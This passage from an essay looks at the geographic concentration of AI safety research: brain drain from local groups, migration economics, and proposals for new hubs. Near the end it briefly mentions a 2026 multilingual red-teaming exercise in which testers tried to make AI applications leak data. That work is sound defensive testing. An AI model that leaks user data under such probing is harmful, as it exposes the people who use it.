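A narrower source is a 2026 classification of the 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted since 2019. A language model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. A search of the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for known safety organisations, fellowships and funders found ties in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and about 150 of the 954 from 2026, or 16%.

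The other 84% probably come mostly from university researchers, who already have a salary and a reason to publish at these conferences wherever their university is. A doctoral student in Munich, for example, may study interpretability because her supervisor does. She doesn't need SPAR, and she would not appear in Clay's 647 fellowship profiles, Kairos's 80 full-time workers or MATS's alumni figures. All three count only people who joined a programme, so they describe the part of the field that is most likely to be in the hubs.

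Leaving her out could make a big difference. Suppose that 80% of the 150 papers with a tie came from the hubs, but only 15% of the other 804 did. The hubs' share of all 954 would then be 25%. These two percentages are invented, because the team recorded organisations, not cities. Some organisations with a tie are outside the hubs. Mila, an institute in Montreal, led almost as many of the papers with a tie as MATS did.

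The count of ties is a lower bound, because the team could only find organisations on its list and may have missed credits deep in an appendix. Much of what people in the hubs write is also missing from conference papers. Only nine of the 2,328 papers were about control, Redwood Research's speciality, and a good deal of that work appears in reports and forum posts. About a quarter of the papers were on adversarial robustness or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which many computer-security researchers would work on without any concern about advanced AI. How dispersed the field looks therefore depends a lot on who counts as a member.

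### What local organisers say

The Vancouver organiser's 2018 complaint about losing members to Berkeley was followed by another from outside the hubs in 2020. In *One hub, or many?*, someone asked on LessWrong whether gathering everyone in the Bay Area had done more good than harm. They had heard of local groups that got much worse or disappeared after losing their best people, and thought this made it harder for newcomers to get involved. Someone who has to move to California for a good conversation is less likely to get involved than someone who can go to a local meetup.

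*Small EA Groups and Invisible Impact*, a post from the effective altruism group in Edinburgh, argues against the same feeling among its members, who tended to think that Oxford was "taking" their best people. The post attributes this to the fact that those who stay come to meetings every month and talk about their exciting work, while those who leave do theirs out of sight. An organiser who judges by what she sees will undervalue the people who left. The post suggests keeping in touch with them and inviting them back to give talks.

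The organiser of AI Safety Brisbane replied that Australia had no AI safety organisations at the time, so some of the more committed members, possibly including the organiser, would probably move to London or the Bay Area. The organiser told members this openly and planned for handovers, as student groups do when members graduate. Nobody had objected so far. But another reader thought it was too easy to call the feeling tribalism. She had become involved through a few close friends at college and was sad that people in smaller places would probably have a harder time.

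An organiser from Hungary was less worried than most about people leaving. The organiser thought that plenty would stay for personal reasons, and that if most of a group's impact came from a few very engaged members, helping them do more mattered more than keeping them. Those who left could still speak at online events and have calls with promising newcomers. New organisations in poorer countries might also give people experience before they applied for international jobs, although the organiser suspected this would work less well for AI safety than for animal welfare.

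*Growing together*, the Hungarian groups' report on 2024, describes two motivated students at the University of Pécs who started an effective altruism group with help from the national one. They moved away the next semester, and the group ended. The report doesn't say where they went, and students move for many reasons, but a group that depends on two people can't survive losing both, whatever the reason. If each organiser has a 30% chance of leaving in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of losing the whole leadership that year is 30% with one organiser, 9% with two and below 1% with four. The real risk for groups with more than one organiser is higher, because friends often leave together.

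AI Safety Hungary moved its courses online in 2024, partly so that people outside Budapest could join. Completion rates were about the same as in person, although the organisers thought online participants probably felt less part of the community. Advertising brought in far more applicants but no more graduates. In autumn 2023, 38 people applied for the introductory course and 16 completed it. A year later, 136 applied and 14 completed it. The organisers believe most of their impact has come from helping a few very talented people into full-time jobs. The report doesn't give the number of those people who left Hungary.

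A group can also build things that other groups use. The Hungarian staff started Amplify, a marketing agency that had helped about 40 organisations by January 2025, and helped set up AI Safety Dublin. Counting the members who stayed in Budapest would not measure either contribution.

BlueDot was so successful that by 2025 experienced organisers and even funders were often asking people who wanted to run a course in their own city why they didn't just send everyone to BlueDot. One of BlueDot's leaders disagreed, saying it was a mistake to hold back just because somebody else was doing similar work. If would-be organisers hold back anyway, an online course could weaken local groups even when none of its students move. Somebody in Budapest can learn the same material from BlueDot, but is less likely to find a friend nearby to work with.

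### Research on brain drain

Economists have measured what a place loses when its researchers leave. Ajay Agrawal, who also studied BITNET, did so for Indian inventors with three other economists. Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011), in *Brain drain or brain bank?*, start from an inventor in India and ask how likely she is to learn from another inventor:

f × (1 + c), if the other inventor also lives in India

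f × (1 + d), if the other inventor is Indian but lives abroad

f, if the other inventor is a foreigner abroad

The estimates of c and d come from 793 Indian patents from 1981 to 2000. The patents these cited were compared with similar patents they hadn't cited. Inventors abroad counted as emigrants if their names were very likely to be Indian. Living in the same country made a citation 81% more likely (c = 0.81), while sharing a nationality at a distance made it only 14% more likely (d = 0.14).

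Suppose f is 10%. A researcher's former colleagues would have an 18.1% chance of learning from her if she stayed, and 11.4% once she had emigrated. They would keep a little under two-thirds of what they used to get from her. India would also lose what she had been learning from others, because she would no longer use it there. For this reason the economists set a high bar for saying that emigration helps the inventors at home as a group. In a large country, d has to be greater than

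1 + 2c + Z/N

where Z is the number of foreign inventors and N the number of Indian ones, at home and abroad. With c = 0.81, the first two terms alone come to 2.6, and the estimate of d was 0.14. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a poor country is generally better off, as far as access to knowledge goes, if its highly skilled workers stay.

They also found that the best people leave, as the organisers say. Indian patents by inventors who later emigrated received about 18 citations each, compared with a little over 2 for the rest. (Only 22 patents were by future emigrants, so a few very successful ones could account for much of the gap.)

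The most important patents, the 5% with the most citations, are an exception. For these, d rose to about 1.0 and c fell to about 0.35, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, so inventors in India apparently drew more on Indians abroad than on those nearby. This gives the Edinburgh post some support, but it rests on 38 patents, and d would still fall short of the threshold unless c were actually zero and there were hardly any foreign inventors.

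Computing is the closest field in the study to AI safety, and it showed no clear benefit from living in the same country. The study suggests this is because Indian software firms draw on knowledge from all over the world. But there were only 105 computing patents, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a benefit of 70%. The data also end in 2000. A Kenyan researcher in London can now spend every evening on a Discord server with her old group in Nairobi, so the connection may be worth more than 14% today.

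### How leaving can add researchers at home

Newer research finds that the chance to emigrate can lead more people to train, an effect that Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that can separate the effects of emigration from its causes, usually because a government suddenly changed its visa rules. When the United States admitted more foreign nurses between 2000 and 2006, 26,835 Filipino nurses went there, but 113,775 new nurses qualified in the Philippines. A study that compared provinces before and after the change estimated that nine nurses qualified for every additional one who left. Similarly, students and workers in India learnt more computer science when it became easier to get an H-1B visa. Some of the Indians who had to come home when their visas expired then helped to build the country's software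 industry.

Batista and colleagues also report benefits to science. When an African scientist trained in the United States returned home, colleagues who had never left published 12% more. In Europe, a 1% increase in emigrants was followed by 0.64% more patent applications in their home countries over the next two years. But productivity in Eastern European firms fell by 6% when skilled workers left for the rest of the EU, although it recovered. International research collaborations in the new member states also declined, because the people with foreign contacts had left.

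The Philippines' experience with nurses is an encouraging precedent for Manila's AI safety group only if two of the conditions that Batista and colleagues set out are met. There has to be enough teaching for the people drawn to the field by the prospect of leaving, and those who stay have to be able to use what they learnt. Online courses largely meet the first condition, since BlueDot can add another evening group for students in Manila, whereas the Philippines had to expand its nursing schools.

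Jobs are the weaker point, because a nurse without an American visa can look for work in a Philippine hospital, but hardly any employers in Manila hire AI safety researchers. In another invented example, 110 people in one city study AI safety because it might get them to London, and 10 of them go. Six of those 10 would otherwise have done safety research at home. If 5% of the 100 who stay end up doing such research, the city gains 5 researchers and loses 6, a net loss of one. If 20% do, the net gain is 14. The same online course could therefore leave a city with fewer safety researchers or more, depending on whether anyone pays the people who stay to do the research.

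The evidence also comes mainly from large middle-income countries such as India, the Philippines and Mexico. IZA World of Labor's *The brain drain from developing countries* likewise predicts that the benefits will go mostly to a limited number of these. An AI safety group with eight members is more like a very small country, because it has no large pool of students from which to replace its best researcher. When she leaves, the next cohort may have nobody to teach it.

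The research supports the organisers who say that losing people hurts, at least for a few years. It also supports the Hungarian organiser's advice, because most of the benefits come through people who send back knowledge, money or contacts, or who return. A group in Brisbane gets none of these benefits if it never hears from the member who joined Anthropic.

### Whether to build more hubs

People who want to influence how OpenAI and Anthropic train their models have a reason to concentrate in the Bay Area, where many funders and experienced managers are also based. A new organisation in a cheaper city would save on rent but give up easy access to these companies and people. Agreeing on an alternative is also hard, as MIRI's search for a new location showed.

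*There should be more AI safety hubs* argues for shared offices in cities that already have many technology workers, such as Seattle, Austin and Montreal. Each office could house new organisations, independent researchers and the remote staff of organisations elsewhere. The post's strongest argument is about mid-career people who cannot easily move. An engineering manager with two children in Denver, for example, may decide against the field if it means moving. A remote job might suit her, and a nearby office would make it less lonely.

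The post also lists objections. The people who could set up a good office have other valuable things to do, and the office costs money. Few people will join a group in a city without an office, but an office is hard to justify without a group. New hubs might also draw people away from places where they would achieve more.

That last objection depends on who uses the new offices. If 100 researchers work in one city, 4,950 pairs of them could meet for lunch. Splitting them evenly among four cities leaves 1,200 pairs, about a quarter as many. But if the 100 stay where they are and 25 people in Denver who would never have moved get an office, that adds 300 pairs and removes none. Pairs are a crude measure, since nobody can regularly have lunch with 99 people. Even so, the case for a new office is much stronger in a city full of people who can't leave than in one whose researchers were about to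 move to London.

The post also claims that a concentrated field is prone to groupthink, and cites as evidence that people in Britain and the Bay Area already have different priorities and learn from arguing about them. This is plausible, but two hubs are a very small sample. Separate offices also don't guarantee independent opinions, since a new group in Lisbon would probably teach a standard curriculum, read the same forum as everyone else and apply to the same two or three funders.

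### What people have tried

Singapore probably has the most developed centre outside the older hubs. The Singapore AI Safety Hub is running its first fellowship from 21 September to 4 December 2026. According to *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*, the programme is full-time and residential, and fellows relocate to Singapore for it. It has no results yet. Because fellows have to relocate, Singapore is another hub rather than an alternative to moving. Joel could go there instead of to Berkeley and be three or four hours from home by air. That would make the field as a whole more geographically diverse, but he would still have left Manila.

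Singapore's government has done much to build up AI safety research there. *Strengthening global AI safety* describes a 2025 conference in Singapore at which more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on priorities for safety research, known as the Singapore Consensus. Nanyang Technological University is also among ETO's ten leading producers of highly cited safety articles, and Singapore accounts for 3% of these articles, more than India. A city without a supportive government or a leading university would find it hard to copy Singapore.

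China produces a lot of safety research but has little that resembles Berkeley's route from a forum to a fellowship to an office. Concordia AI and a government-backed institute work on safety in Beijing, and Tsinghua has more highly cited safety articles than any other organisation. Few foreigners seem to move to China for this work. Chinese researchers presumably entered the field mainly through their own universities, so online programmes in English did not draw most of them in and do not keep them there. India's fifteenfold growth in articles also suggests that university departments can spread the research faster than programmes do. However, Indian articles average 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones, partly because many are recent.

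AI safety groups in other places have published few outcomes. AI Safety South Africa works from Cape Town, and there are organisations in Argentina, Mexico, Colombia and Chile. In 2026, an online map of AI safety communities had seven entries for all of Africa, fewer than for the Netherlands. It had none for South Korea, which makes many of the memory chips that AI companies need. No group in Africa or Latin America seems to have published where its former members now live.

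The best-documented results outside the hubs are European organisations that grew out of local groups. A student group at the École Normale Supérieure in France led to ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, and to CeSIA, a safety centre in Paris. Two of the founders of Timaeus, an interpretability organisation, met at a conference in London, then spent time together at an office in Amsterdam run by the Dutch effective altruism group. One of them, Stan van Wingerden, says the office played a major role in starting their collaboration. A short visit to a hub was enough for them to meet, and they could develop the collaboration elsewhere. Like the histories of online groups, these successes don't show how often such an office leads to a new organisation.

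A 2026 proposal would send experienced founders to cities such as Seoul, Jakarta or Kyiv for three to six months to start a group with a local leader and then move on. A critic replied that such a group depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that existing organisations could advise the local leader without sending anyone. One of the proposal's targets is to get at least five people from each new city into further fellowships or AI safety jobs. Many of these positions are in London or Berkeley, so an effort to create new hubs could still end up sending people to the existing ones.

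### What survives when people move

People who want a more geographically diverse field usually hope for more talent, more influence on governments and a wider range of views. They would get some of this even if everyone they recruited moved to a hub.

The field keeps most of the gain in talent when people move to the hubs. Evidence on olympiad medallists suggests that a gifted mathematician from Nairobi may well do better research in London than at home. The field loses only the people who can't or won't move. In the first invented example, these could be the 10 newcomers who stay where they are, who make up a ninth of the year's intake. If they are mostly experienced people with families, the loss would be disproportionately serious, because organisations are short of managers.

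Emigrants find it harder to keep their influence on governments at home. A Romanian researcher who works in London can still write to her member of the European Parliament, but she is less likely to know which official in Bucharest is drafting the rules or to be available for meetings there. In 2026 Romania was one of seven EU countries without an AI safety group. Emigrants do sometimes change politics at home. Batista and colleagues describe an experiment in which a programme to help Cape Verdean immigrants integrate in Portugal also raised voting among their closest contacts in Cape Verde by 12%. Influencing whether people vote is very different from advising on AI regulation, however, and a government that wants advice on a bill will generally ask someone who can meet its officials in person.

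Singapore's influence came from people working in Singapore. Its officials had a budget and a mandate, so they could convene scientists, publish the results and continue the work the following year. Fifty Singaporeans working for Anthropic in San Francisco couldn't have done that, though they might well have improved Anthropic's models.

A variety of views probably survives on some subjects more than others. Someone who grew up under a government that censored the internet will still remember it in Berkeley, and may worry more than her colleagues about who controls a powerful AI system. But daily contact with those colleagues may bring her other opinions closer to theirs, and a mentor who holds the prevailing opinions may have chosen her partly because she seemed to share them. Online programmes with mentors in the hubs could narrow the range of views in the same way among people who never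 leave home.

Practical knowledge of a place fades after people leave it. In 2026 testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data, in English and in regional languages. Their report, listed in Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), found that the protections were inconsistent and didn't work well enough across languages. Joel could run most of those tests in Tagalog from a desk in London. After five years there, he might no longer know which apps people in Manila were using, or what they had started telling those apps.
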